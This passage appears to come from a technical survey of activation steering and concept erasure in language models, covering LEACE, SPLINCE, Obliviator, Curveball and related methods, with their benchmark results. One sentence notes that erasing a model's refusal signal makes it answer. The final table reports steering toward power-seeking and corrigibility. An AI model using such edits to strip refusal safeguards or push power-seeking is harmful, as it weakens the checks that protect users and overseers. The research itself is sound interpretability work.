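k(x) = c₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) / (c₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ c₁)

Here k(x) measures how much of the source concept is present, and the activation moves from source towards target in proportion to k(x). If c₂ = 0, the formula becomes LEACE. If every input belongs to one of the two concepts, then c₂ = −c₁ and the formula becomes the two-way switch.

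Suppose activations have mean (0,0) and an identity covariance matrix, and the source and target concepts are equally common, with means at (2,0) and (0,2). MidSteer maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₁ + x₂), which moves the source mean to the target mean and leaves the target mean in place. A reflection along the difference between the two means maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₁), which swaps the means.

The target stays in place here because the two means are at right angles. If the target mean is at (1, 2), MidSteer still moves the source mean to it, but also moves the target mean to (0.5, 3). The theorem does not guarantee that inputs already showing the target concept stay unchanged. They change little only if k(x) is close to zero for them, which is plausible for two rare subjects in a large and varied sample of text.

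### Tests of MidSteer

Gaintseva and colleagues tested three switches on Llama 2 7B with about 80 question templates, such as "What types of {} are there?", and ten runs of each. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the score for the target concept, first on prompts about the source and then on prompts about the target. The strength is 3 for all methods:

| Switch | Unsteered | Reflection | Two-way switch | MidSteer |
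|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to motorcycle | 0.1 / 9.7 | 7.8 / 4.4 | 7.5 / 3.4 | 9.5 / 9.8 |
| Dog to cat | 0.2 / 9.7 | 5.1 / 1.7 | 5.3 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 9.7 |
| Chihuahua to muffin | 0.0 / 9.7 | 5.0 / 6.8 | 6.2 / 8.8 | 7.9 / 9.7 |

MidSteer changed answers to the source prompts most and left answers to the target prompts unchanged, and no unrelated subject lost more than 0.3 points. At strength 5, it lowered scores on neighbouring subjects more than the other methods did. When it replaced chihuahuas with muffins, the score for answers about dogs in general fell from 9.7 to 3.7, while it fell to 7.3 with the reflection and 9.2 with the two-way switch.

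The theorem applies at strength 1, where MidSteer barely changed the text. Prompts about horses still scored 9.7 for horses and 0.1 for motorcycles, compared with 1.2 and 8.6 at strength 2. We can therefore infer little about the settings that worked from optimality in squared distance. The baselines are also easy to beat on the target prompts, because both swap the two concepts by design. A more demanding baseline would be an ordinary steering vector applied only when a gate detects horses.

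On the image generator SDXL, a strength of 1 was enough for MidSteer to raise the similarity between pictures made from horse prompts and the word "motorcycle" from 49.1 to 68.7. The similarity for pictures made from motorcycle prompts stayed at 70.7. At their standard strength of 2, both two-way methods changed the horse pictures equally well, but lowered the similarity for the motorcycle pictures to about 53.

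Safety-related concepts gave weaker results on language models. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2 7B. At strength 5, MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the edit suppressed one concept without adding the other. The reflection did not reduce toxicity at that strength and ruined answers on unrelated subjects. On Qwen 2.5 14B, MidSteer lost its advantage. It lowered toxicity from 0.265 to 0.256, while the two-way switch lowered it to 0.244.

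Estimating the covariance matrix takes most of the time. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 prompts, which took under 30 minutes for Qwen 2.5 14B, though about 5,000 were enough in a test on Llama. The matrix can be reused for every concept in the same model, and adding a concept takes about a minute. Since the edit is one fixed affine map, it can be built into the attention layer's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

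### Matching means and covariances

Singh and colleagues apply their steering function only to activations of the source class. They prove that if the classes just need to end up with equal means, the affine map with the smallest mean squared change is a shift by the difference in means, m₂ − m₁. This result justifies the ordinary steering vector in terms of guardedness, in addition to the justification from optimal transport. In the four-point example, shifting the points with label 1 by (−2,0) has the same effect on them as the smallest switch.

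If the covariances must also match, the smallest affine edit is m₂ + A (x − m₁), where A is the same matrix as in the transport map between two Gaussians. This also holds for non-Gaussian data, because the conditions involve only means and covariances.

Word vectors can still cluster by gender after their class means are made equal, even though no linear classifier can then detect gender. Matching the covariances as well removes some of this structure. The average squared distance between two independent activations depends only on their means and covariances, so once both match, it is the same within a class as between classes. Even with equal average distances, smaller groups of neighbours can still share a label.

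Both functions need to know which class an input belongs to, so in practice they need a gate. For gender in short biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that was right 96.8% of the time. They then moved the activations it classified as male onto the female ones and trained a new profession classifier on the result. Each cell gives the gap in recognition rates between women and men, followed by the classifier's accuracy in per cent:

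| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 / 79.9 | 0.168 / 67.6 | 0.143 / 78.6 |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7 | 0.093 / 67.0 | 0.133 / 79.5 |
| Equal means | 0.141 / 79.7 | 0.094 / 67.0 | 0.139 / 79.7 |
| Equal means and covariances | 0.093 / 78.5 | 0.070 / 66.0 | 0.085 / 78.3 |

LEACE and the shift do about equally well, as expected, since both remove only the difference in means. Matching covariances cuts the original gap by 40% to 58% and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The share of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours with the same gender also falls to about 52%, roughly chance.

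Covariance matching brought no extra benefit in a second test, which used tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Both edits kept a sentiment classifier's bias from growing as the training data became more lopsided. In the most lopsided data, where 95% of the positive tweets were in African-American English, accuracy fell to 63.5%. Some loss was unavoidable because dialect now predicted sentiment well.

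To reduce toxicity, Singh and colleagues edited the last-layer activation of GPT-2 large at each generation step where it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. Matching the means of the two classes lowered the toxicity rate from 25% to 16%, and matching their covariances as well lowered it to 9%. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first edit and 30.7 with the second, so some of the second edit's extra effect may come from disturbing the activations more. The best rival method reached 2% toxicity at a perplexity of 27.2, but it requires additional training.

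This gain contrasts with the results for Linear-AcT, where stretching each coordinate added almost nothing to a shift. A full covariance matrix also captures correlations between coordinates, which may explain the difference, but the models and layers differed too, so the cause is unclear. Estimating a full matrix takes a lot of data, and for Llama 2 Singh and colleagues first reduced the activations to 768 dimensions. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a toy experiment in which more flexible steering functions could achieve more but needed more examples.

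### Keeping some directions and damping others

SEA (Qiu et al., 2024) was one of the stronger methods in the TruthfulQA comparison with IDEEA. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), SEA decomposes the cross-covariance between neutral activations and positive or negative ones, which ranks directions by how strongly the two sets of activations vary together. It then builds an operator that edits the current activation, keeping the leading directions for the positive examples and removing those for the negative ones. A non-linear variant first applies a non-linear function to the activation, edits the result in the same way, and then maps it back.

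SEA measures covariance with other activations rather than with a label, as LEACE does. The subject of a question affects both good and bad answers, so its direction can rank high for both, and SEA's two rules then conflict. This could explain some of SEA's uneven results across models, though no experiment has tested it.

Removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. In *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering* (2025), a hard projection suppressed the main directions behind false image descriptions more strongly than a gradual reduction did, but lowered overall performance.

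Conceptors are matrices that apply such a gradual reduction to every direction. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) compute the correlation matrix R of activations that show a task and replace h with beta C h, where C = R (R + a⁻² I)⁻¹ and the aperture a sets how much passes through. Along a direction where R has eigenvalue lambda, C keeps the fraction lambda / (lambda + a⁻²), so with a = 1 it keeps 90%, 50% and 9% for eigenvalues of 9, 1 and 0.1. On GPT-J, a 6B model from 2021, conceptors produced the right antonym 52% of the time, compared with 21% for adding the mean activation and 31% for adding it after subtracting a general mean. For capitals of countries, the figures were 82%, 32% and 64%. Conceptors can also be combined like logical conditions, and a conceptor for "both tasks" beat the average of two steering vectors on three combined tasks.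 Postmus and Abreu left the effect on general ability for later research, which is a serious gap because the matrix rescales everything in the activation, including information unrelated to the task.

### When erasing is enough

Erasing a concept is better than setting it to a chosen value when no value is right. A classifier that sorts job applications should not use gender, and a researcher who asks whether BERT relies on part of speech has no replacement tag in mind. Erasure can also stop a behaviour if the model does what one wants once the signal is gone. For example, a model that doesn't recognise a reason to refuse will usually answer. In tests by Abdullaev and colleagues, removing the refusal signal also did far less damage than adding a vector against it.

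Erasure is the wrong tool for making a model produce a particular behaviour. Erasing the difference between French and English stops later layers from reading the language linearly from the edited activations, but it does not make the model answer in French. That requires either setting the score to its value in French text or moving the English activations onto the French ones.

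## What linear erasure leaves behind

After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict the erased concept across the whole dataset better than a constant guess. But a small neural network often can, and even a linear classifier may be able to within a subgroup. The edit also weakens useful concepts that correlate with the erased one. Newer erasers address each of these problems separately, but erasing a concept completely always removes some information about anything associated with it.

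### Equal means, different spread

Suppose activations are single numbers. They are −1 or 1 in one class and −3 or 3 in the other, with equal probability within each class. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet checking whether |x| is above 2 identifies the class every time. A neural network needs only two hidden units to compute |x|, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured how much of a concept survives in this form in real embeddings. It used four image models and CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" or "blond hair". For each of 85 pairs of attributes, it erased one attribute with LEACE and trained new classifiers to recover it. Linear classifiers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and between 0.54 and 0.55 on photographs of new people. A network with two hidden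 layers reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among people who shared the other attribute of the pair, the best classifier's advantage over guessing was 92% to 97% of its advantage on unedited embeddings.

The weak linear signal on new people is probably an estimation error, since LEACE equalises the class means of a sample, not of the whole population. As a rough upper limit, a linear classifier could reach an AUROC on new data of

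Φ(√((d − 1) / (2 n p (1 − p))))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, d is the number of dimensions, n the number of fitting examples and p the share that show the concept. With 768 dimensions and classes of equal size, this gives 0.55 for 100,000 examples and 0.65 for 10,000. Contrast sets for steering often contain only a few hundred, so an eraser fitted on one may leave much more of the concept in new inputs.

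### Keeping a correlated concept

Erasing gender from biographies also removes some information about profession, because the two are associated. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to prevent this. Write c_z for the covariance of the activation with the concept label and c_y for its covariance with the label of a useful task. Their method, SPLINCE, uses the matrix P with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies

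P c_z = 0 and P c_y = c_y

The first condition is LEACE's, and the second keeps the covariance with the task exactly as it was.

When both labels have two classes, SPLINCE and LEACE map an activation x to x − s(x) v, where v is the difference in means. They differ only in the score s(x). LEACE uses the score from the least-squares probe for the concept, while SPLINCE removes the part of that score that correlates with the task label, then rescales the rest. Because the SPLINCE score is uncorrelated with the task label, subtracting s(x) v doesn't change the covariance between the activations and that label.

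For example, suppose the activations have mean (0,0) and an identity covariance matrix, c_z points along (1,0), and c_y points along (0.6,0.8). LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), which shrinks the task's covariance to (0,0.8). SPLINCE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.75 x₂, x₂), which also sends (1,0) to zero but leaves (0.6,0.8) unchanged. The mean squared change in the activations is 1 for LEACE and 1.56 for SPLINCE. In general, SPLINCE's mean squared change is 1 / (1 − c²) times LEACE's, where c is the cosine similarity of the two covariances after whitening. At c = 0.9 it is more than five times as large, and if the covariances are parallel, no solution exists.

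Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession has a stereotype score and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the fact. The first number in each cell is the factor by which a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". The second is the same factor for the factual score. A value of 1 means no effect.

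| Model | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.7 | 0.80 / 5.9 | 0.85 / 12.1 | 0.79 / 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.2 | 0.84 / 4.8 | 0.88 / 16.3 | 0.81 / 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.0 | 0.87 / 3.5 | 0.88 / 7.7 | 0.82 / 13.4 |

All three erasers removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept the most factual information, but the factual effect still grew by more than half on both Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third on Llama 3. On a second test, where the model must work out which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers on two of the three models.

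SPLINCE recovers no information that LEACE loses. In the example, (0, x₂) and (0.75 x₂, x₂) both contain only x₂. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization on the edited activations makes the same predictions after any two projections that collapse the same directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* confirmed this on medical images, where the scores of retrained linear classifiers after SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009. With regularization, SPLINCE did better in classification tests as the association between task and concept grew stronger.

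The extra constraint should therefore matter most when the layers that read the activation stay fixed, as they do in steering. But steering usually edits middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails there, possibly because its edits are larger.

Another approach is to separate the two concepts before erasing one. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures how much harder one concept becomes to predict after LEACE removes another, then trains a transformation to reduce this interference. Applying the transformation before existing erasers raised accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy by 21.9 points on average, at similar levels of leakage.

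### Readable within subgroups

Suppose that a dataset contains equally many nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons are women. Each activation is again a single number:

| Group | Share of the data | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Male nurses | 10% | 8 |
| Female nurses | 40% | 2 |
| Male surgeons | 40% | −2 |
| Female surgeons | 10% | −8 |

The mean for women is 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · (−8) = 0, and the mean for men is 0.2 · 8 + 0.8 · (−2) = 0. Because the means are equal, LEACE would leave these activations unchanged. But a threshold at 5 perfectly separates men from women among the nurses, and a threshold at −5 does the same among the surgeons.

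*Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that this is hard to avoid. The covariance between activation and concept splits into a part within the task groups and a part between them:

Cov(x, z) = average covariance within groups + q (1 − q) (r₁ − r₀) (g₁ − g₀)

Here q is the share of the data in the first group, r₁ and r₀ are the shares of the first and second groups that show the concept, and g₁ and g₀ are the groups' mean activations. LEACE makes the total covariance zero. If the concept is more common in one group and the groups still have different means, the last term is not zero, so the covariance within at least one group must offset it. In the example, the last term is 0.96 and the covariance within each profession is −0.96.

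Even when the concept is equally common in both groups, LEACE can leave it readable within them. It removes only one direction for a two-class concept, which is not enough if the concept has a different direction in each group.

In the example, erasing the concept also affects the useful task, because it brings together the people who fit the association, who are the majority. After erasure, the typical nurse and the typical surgeon are only 4 apart, while the two rare groups are 16 apart.

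*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the concept's covariance within each task-label group and leaves the covariance between groups. It applies ordinary LEACE to two labels, one for each group. Each label equals the concept label z minus the group's average z for members of that group, and 0 for everyone else. This produces a single affine map that removes at most two directions and can be applied to a new input without knowing its task label. But the concept stays linearly readable over the whole dataset to the extent that the task label predicts it.

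The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The classifiers for the tube also received the diagnosis, and their scores measure how well they detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

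| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE would have passed the usual checks here. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new patients, the best classifier that wasn't given the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 obtained from the diagnosis alone.

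TC-LEACE restored three quarters of the linear accuracy lost with LEACE, but it did not hide the tube any better on new patients. One reason is that each fitting set had only about 100 patients with a tube but no collapsed lung. When the eraser was fitted on the same embeddings that it edited, a linear classifier within the two groups scored 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE, and 0.50 and 0.48 after TC-LEACE. The method therefore works as the theory predicts, given enough data. On CelebA, it reduced the damage to the task mainly for strongly associated attributes, and the improvement over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

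The last row also qualifies the first two gaps. LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.176 but the small network's by only 0.021, so most of the task information remained in non-linear form, as did much of the concept.

### Erasing with kernels and quadratic features

To guard against non-linear classifiers, one can map the activations to non-linear features and then erase the concept linearly from those. In the opening example, the feature x² has a mean of 1 in one class and 9 in the other, so a linear eraser can detect the difference. Kernels make this practical for very large sets of features. In 2022, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues kernelized RLACE, and Shao and colleagues kernelized SAL.

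Protection against one kind of classifier did not extend to another. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that these methods stop only linear classifiers in the chosen feature space. A classifier that applies a further non-linear function to those features can still detect the concept.

Two distributions can have the same mean and variance and still differ. Suppose one class takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and the other takes the value 0 with probability 3/4 and the values −2 and 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so no classifier that computes a weighted sum of x and x² can beat a constant guess in average loss. But checking whether |x| equals 1 identifies the class every time.

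A quadratic version of LEACE would have to stop classifiers that use all products of two coordinates. By the same argument as for LEACE, this requires equal class covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀ as well as equal means. An affine map that does not know the class must then satisfy

P (Σ₁ − Σ₀) Pᵀ = 0

If the difference between the covariances has full rank, P must delete at least half the dimensions, whereas LEACE deletes at most one. The opening example has only one dimension, so P must delete it.

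Using a separate map for each class, as in the covariance matching of Singh and colleagues, avoids this loss. But this method requires the class of each input, and like oracle LEACE, it can add new traces of the label.

### Aiming at full independence

If the edited activations are statistically independent of the concept, no classifier of any kind can do better than guessing. Early attempts to achieve this trained the eraser against a neural network that learned to recover the concept. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg found that a new classifier trained after the erasure could often still recover it.

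Akbari and colleagues instead minimise a direct measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). On n examples, one estimates it as

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²

K contains the similarity of every pair of activations, L contains the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when similar activations tend to have the same label. If similarity is the dot product, HSIC equals the sum of the squared covariances, which LEACE already sets to zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true value of HSIC is zero only when the activations and labels are fully independent.

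The Obliviator method trains a series of small networks. Each one lowers the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping a high HSIC between its output and the original activations, and between its output and the task label if there is one. Between rounds, another step makes the useful information easier for the next network to extract.

Akbari and colleagues lowered the accuracy of non-linear classifiers to close to that of guessing the most common label on two tasks with tweets and one with biographies. With the best earlier methods, accuracy stayed 8 to 12 points above that level on BERT's original embeddings, and 12 to 14 points above it when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task.

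Erasing gender from the biographies with Obliviator also removed much of the information about profession. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) later compared methods at a gender accuracy of 56%, which is close to guessing. Profession accuracy was about 56% with Obliviator, or 61% if it could use the profession labels, and about 74% with the paper's own method, which didn't use them.

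Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an activation and rebuild it. The encoder e turns the activation x into a code e(x), and the decoder d rebuilds x from the code and the concept label c. Training minimises

average of |x − d(e(x), c)|² + lambda · HSIC(e(x), c)

The second term removes the concept from the code. The first term keeps everything else in the code, because the decoder receives the concept separately and has to get the rest from it.

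In the opening example, a perfect encoder keeps only the sign of x. The sign is independent of the class, and together with the class it determines x. Replacing the class label before decoding turns −1 into −3, so the same networks can also switch the concept.

Simai and colleagues prove that a code that is independent of the concept and allows perfect reconstruction keeps as much information about x as any concept-independent code can. Trained networks only approximate this ideal. The theorem also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else, which is not true of gender and profession. In simulations, small departures from this assumption caused only small losses.

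For steering, the method adds the difference between two decoded activations, one with the label "non-toxic" and one with "toxic", to the original activation. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this lowered toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a single vector lowered it to 0.076, and matching means and covariances lowered it to 0.078, so most of the reduction did not depend on the non-linear map. The non-linear map produced slightly more fluent text than either alternative, and all three methods stayed about equally close to the prompt's topic.

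### What complete erasure must cost

Better methods can lower the price of full independence, but not to zero. In the example with nurses and surgeons, let the activations be independent of gender. Any classifier that uses them must then label the same share r of women and men as nurses. Since 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, its error rate is at least

(|0.8 − r| + |0.2 − r|) / 2 ≥ 0.3

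Therefore, no classifier can recognise the profession more than 70% of the time, even though guessing from gender alone is right 80% of the time. Linear erasure imposes no such limit. In the table above, both genders have the same mean activation, but the sign still gives the profession without error.

Even full independence from the concept can leave it detectable within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if the task and the concept are associated, activations that are independent of the concept overall but still informative about the task must reveal the concept within at least one task group. For example, if gender is associated with profession, activations that keep information about profession cannot hide gender both in the whole population and within every profession.

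Some of the losses measured so far were avoidable. At the same level of erasure, the autoencoder kept 18 points more profession accuracy than Obliviator did without profession labels, which means that much of Obliviator's loss came from the method. Akbari and colleagues also found that the loss depends on the model. With profession labels, Obliviator lost only a little accuracy on embeddings from DeepSeek's 7B model, and they conclude that the losses partly reflect how a model entangles two concepts.

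### Does the model use what is left?

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues anticipate the objection that a non-linear classifier could still detect an erased concept. They cite research describing networks as encoding features in linear subspaces, and suggest that successful erasure in deep networks may not need non-linear methods. If later layers read a concept only linearly, traces that only a non-linear classifier can detect do not affect the model's behaviour.

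The part-of-speech experiments support them to some extent, because they show that the LLaMA models rely on the linear signal. But the experiments do not show that the models make no use of the rest. Every feed-forward network in a transformer is non-linear and could compute something like |x|.

The CelebA results show that the concept is still available after the edit, but not whether an existing model uses it, because the classifiers were trained on the edited embeddings. They also concern image models. The tests in *MidSteer* are more relevant because they measured what language models wrote after LEACE. But LEACE edited only the attention outputs in those tests, so its weak effect at normal strength may have nothing to do with non-linear information.

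Whether linear erasure is enough also depends on how the activations will be used. When steering a frozen model, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the model uses the concept linearly, then check this against its behaviour. But linear erasure doesn't protect the concept when someone else can train a new non-linear classifier on the edited embeddings, as with shared medical data. A direct test for frozen models would compare LEACE with the autoencoder, using the same concept label to decode every activation. If the autoencoder changed the model's use of the concept much more, with equal damage to other abilities, the model must have been using non-linear information that LEACE leaves behind.

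## Steering along curves with kernel methods

If the activations that show a behaviour lie along a curve, adding a fixed vector can move them off it. Curveball steering, published in March 2026, is designed to follow the curve by taking a straight step in a space of non-linear features and mapping the result back. In its developers' tests on two small models, it moved multiple-choice answers further than a single vector did in seven of eight cases. It did worse on the tone of free text in one of the models, and there is little evidence that curvature explains the gains.

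### Circles, curves and separate points

The best-known curved feature is the day of the week, whose seven activations lie around a circle in calendar order. The months form a similar circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that, in Mistral 7B, adding "very early" moves a day's activation towards the previous day and adding "very late" towards the next. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

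Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered along such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve:

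| Distance between activations | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| In a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Moving an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday took the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. When the activation moved in a straight line instead, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words.

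But both paths start and end at the same averages, so a single vector is enough to turn Monday into Thursday. A steering method usually adds its vector once, so the activation doesn't pass through the points in between. The shape of the path matters only if steering stops partway, or if inputs start at different points on the curve and so need different vectors.

The points between days on the circle may not mean anything either. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered the same model at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by about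 a minute, while an equally large push outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate weekday states that happen to be arranged in a circle. Steering between them requires the right vector for each pair, not a curve. They caution that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour could behave differently.

We can infer little about honesty from this, because honesty has no natural cycle or sequence of values. Li and colleagues found that truth occupies several dimensions, but this doesn't show that it lies on a curve. A flat plane also has several dimensions, and adding vectors works well on a plane.

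The closest evidence comes from *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), which recorded activations for about 2,000 persona descriptions in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested which measure of distance best predicts which of two personas behaves more like a third. On Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time. Rescaling each direction by its variance raised this to 64.3%, following chains of neighbouring personas raised it to 65.8%, and doing both raised it to 68.2%. Uneven scaling and curvature therefore each seem to account for a few percentage points of the error.

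Steering from one persona to another along such a chain gave more consistent dialogue than steering along a straight line, but only for pairs of personas where the chain was much longer than the line. A persona combines many traits, so this is weak evidence that a single trait such as honesty follows a curve.

### Kernel PCA and the six steps of Curveball

Kernel PCA runs a principal component analysis (PCA) after replacing each activation with a longer list of non-linear features. *Curveball Steering* uses the polynomial kernel

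k(x, y) = (x · y + c)^p

with degree p = 2 or 3 and a constant c. For two coordinates, p = 2 and c = 0, this equals the dot product of two feature vectors of the form

(x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²)

An activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, so it has about 2.1 million such features at degree 2. Kernel PCA doesn't have to compute them, because it needs only the value of k for each pair of training activations.

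The method has six steps:

1. Record the activations of the contrast set at one layer, keep 1,500 to 2,000 of them, and subtract their mean.
2. Compute k for every pair, centre the resulting table, and find its 20 leading eigenvectors. They give 20 coordinates z(x) for any activation x, each a weighted sum of its similarities to the training activations.
3. Average the coordinates of each class, and let u be the direction of length 1 from the negative mean to the positive mean.
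4. For each new token, compute z(x) and add alpha u.
5. Map both z(x) and the shifted point back to activation space with an approximate inverse g.
6. Add back the part of x that the first reconstruction missed.

The result is

x' = g(z(x) + alpha u) + (x − g(z(x)))

The last step is essential because 20 coordinates cannot fully describe 2,048 numbers. The method still adds a vector to x, but this vector, g(z(x) + alpha u) − g(z(x)), depends on x. When alpha = 0, the activation does not change.

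With degree 1, the features are the original coordinates and centring removes the constant c, so kernel PCA becomes ordinary PCA. If the inverse is also linear, the method is linear PCA steering, which gives every input the same push along the difference in means after projection onto the 20 leading components.

### A straight step that bends

The quarter circle from the first section shows how degree 2 produces a curve. Suppose the training activations are spread evenly along the circle of radius 1 from (1,0), the negative end, to (0,1), the positive end. Their three features vary most along the line from (1,0,0) to (0,0,1). If we keep only that component, the coordinate is, up to a constant factor,

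z = x₂² − x₁²

It runs from −1 at (1,0) to 1 at (0,1). Suppose also that the inverse returns the point on the arc with the required z. The table compares equal steps in z with equal steps along the straight line:

| z | Curved path | Straight path | Straight path's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| −0.5 | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.79 |
| 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
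| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.79 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The curved path always stays at distance 1. The same step in z also moves different points differently. Adding 0.5 to z moves (1, 0) by (−0.13, 0.5), but it moves (0.71, 0.71) by (−0.21, 0.16), which is half as far and in a different direction.

### Why the inverse is only approximate

In feature space, the midpoint between (1,0,0) and (0,0,1) is (0.5, 0, 0.5). An activation with these features would need x₁² = x₂² = 0.5 and x₁x₂ = 0, which is impossible. Most points in feature space correspond to no activation, so an inverse can only return a plausible one. The inverse in the example relies on the training activations lying on an arc.

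*Curveball Steering* describes two inverses. One is a weighted average of the training activations aᵢ, with coordinates zᵢ:

g(z) = [sum of wᵢ aᵢ] / [sum of wᵢ]

The weights wᵢ come from the same radial kernel as in CHaRS, applied to the distance between z and zᵢ.

An average stays within the region the training activations span, which limits how far steering can move an activation, however large alpha is. But the kernel's default bandwidth is the median distance between training points, so an activation that far from z still gets 61% of the maximum weight. The average may then give substantial weight to much of the training set and change little as z moves.

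The other inverse is a regression from coordinates to activations. The paper says it uses the average for synthetic data and the regression for language models, but it also says the average was more stable for steering, so it is unclear which one produced the main results. The inverse behind those results cannot have been linear, because a linear inverse would give every input the same push, and the measured pushes varied in length.

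The developers prefer polynomial kernels to radial ones because a low-degree polynomial captures the overall shape of the data with few parameters, while a radial kernel mainly preserves local neighbourhoods. A radial kernel also falls towards zero far from the training data, so all distant activations get nearly the same coordinates. With a degree-3 polynomial, by contrast, doubling the length of an activation multiplies the leading terms by eight, which can put z far outside the range that the inverse was fitted on.

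### Curvature as a dial

One test of whether curvature matters placed two classes on patches of a sphere embedded in 512 dimensions. The sphere's radius was 10 / kappa, with kappa ranging from 0.1 to 20, so a larger kappa meant a more curved surface. The steering strength ranged from 0 to 20. Below kappa = 2, Curveball and straight-line steering did about equally well. Above about 8, straight-line steering moved points far from the data, and above 10, Curveball's deviation was about a third as large as that of straight-line steering. Curveball also came at least as close to the centre of the target class as straight-line steering in 72.9% of the settings.

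Changing kappa changes the size of the data as well as their curvature. Relative to the sphere, the same straight push is 200 times as large at kappa = 20 as at kappa = 0.1, and it would overshoot a small flat patch too. Curveball used the weighted average, which cannot overshoot by much. Its strength parameter, alpha, is also in kernel coordinates rather than activation units, so equal values of alpha do not mean equal pushes. A fairer test would keep the size of the data fixed, vary their curvature, and compare the methods at the same distance moved.

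### Results on two small models

The developers then tested Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They used a larger language model to generate thousands of contrast examples per trait. For the first four traits, the table gives the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For the last four, it gives the rise in a judge model's score for free text, out of 100. "Linear" means adding the difference in means.

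| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
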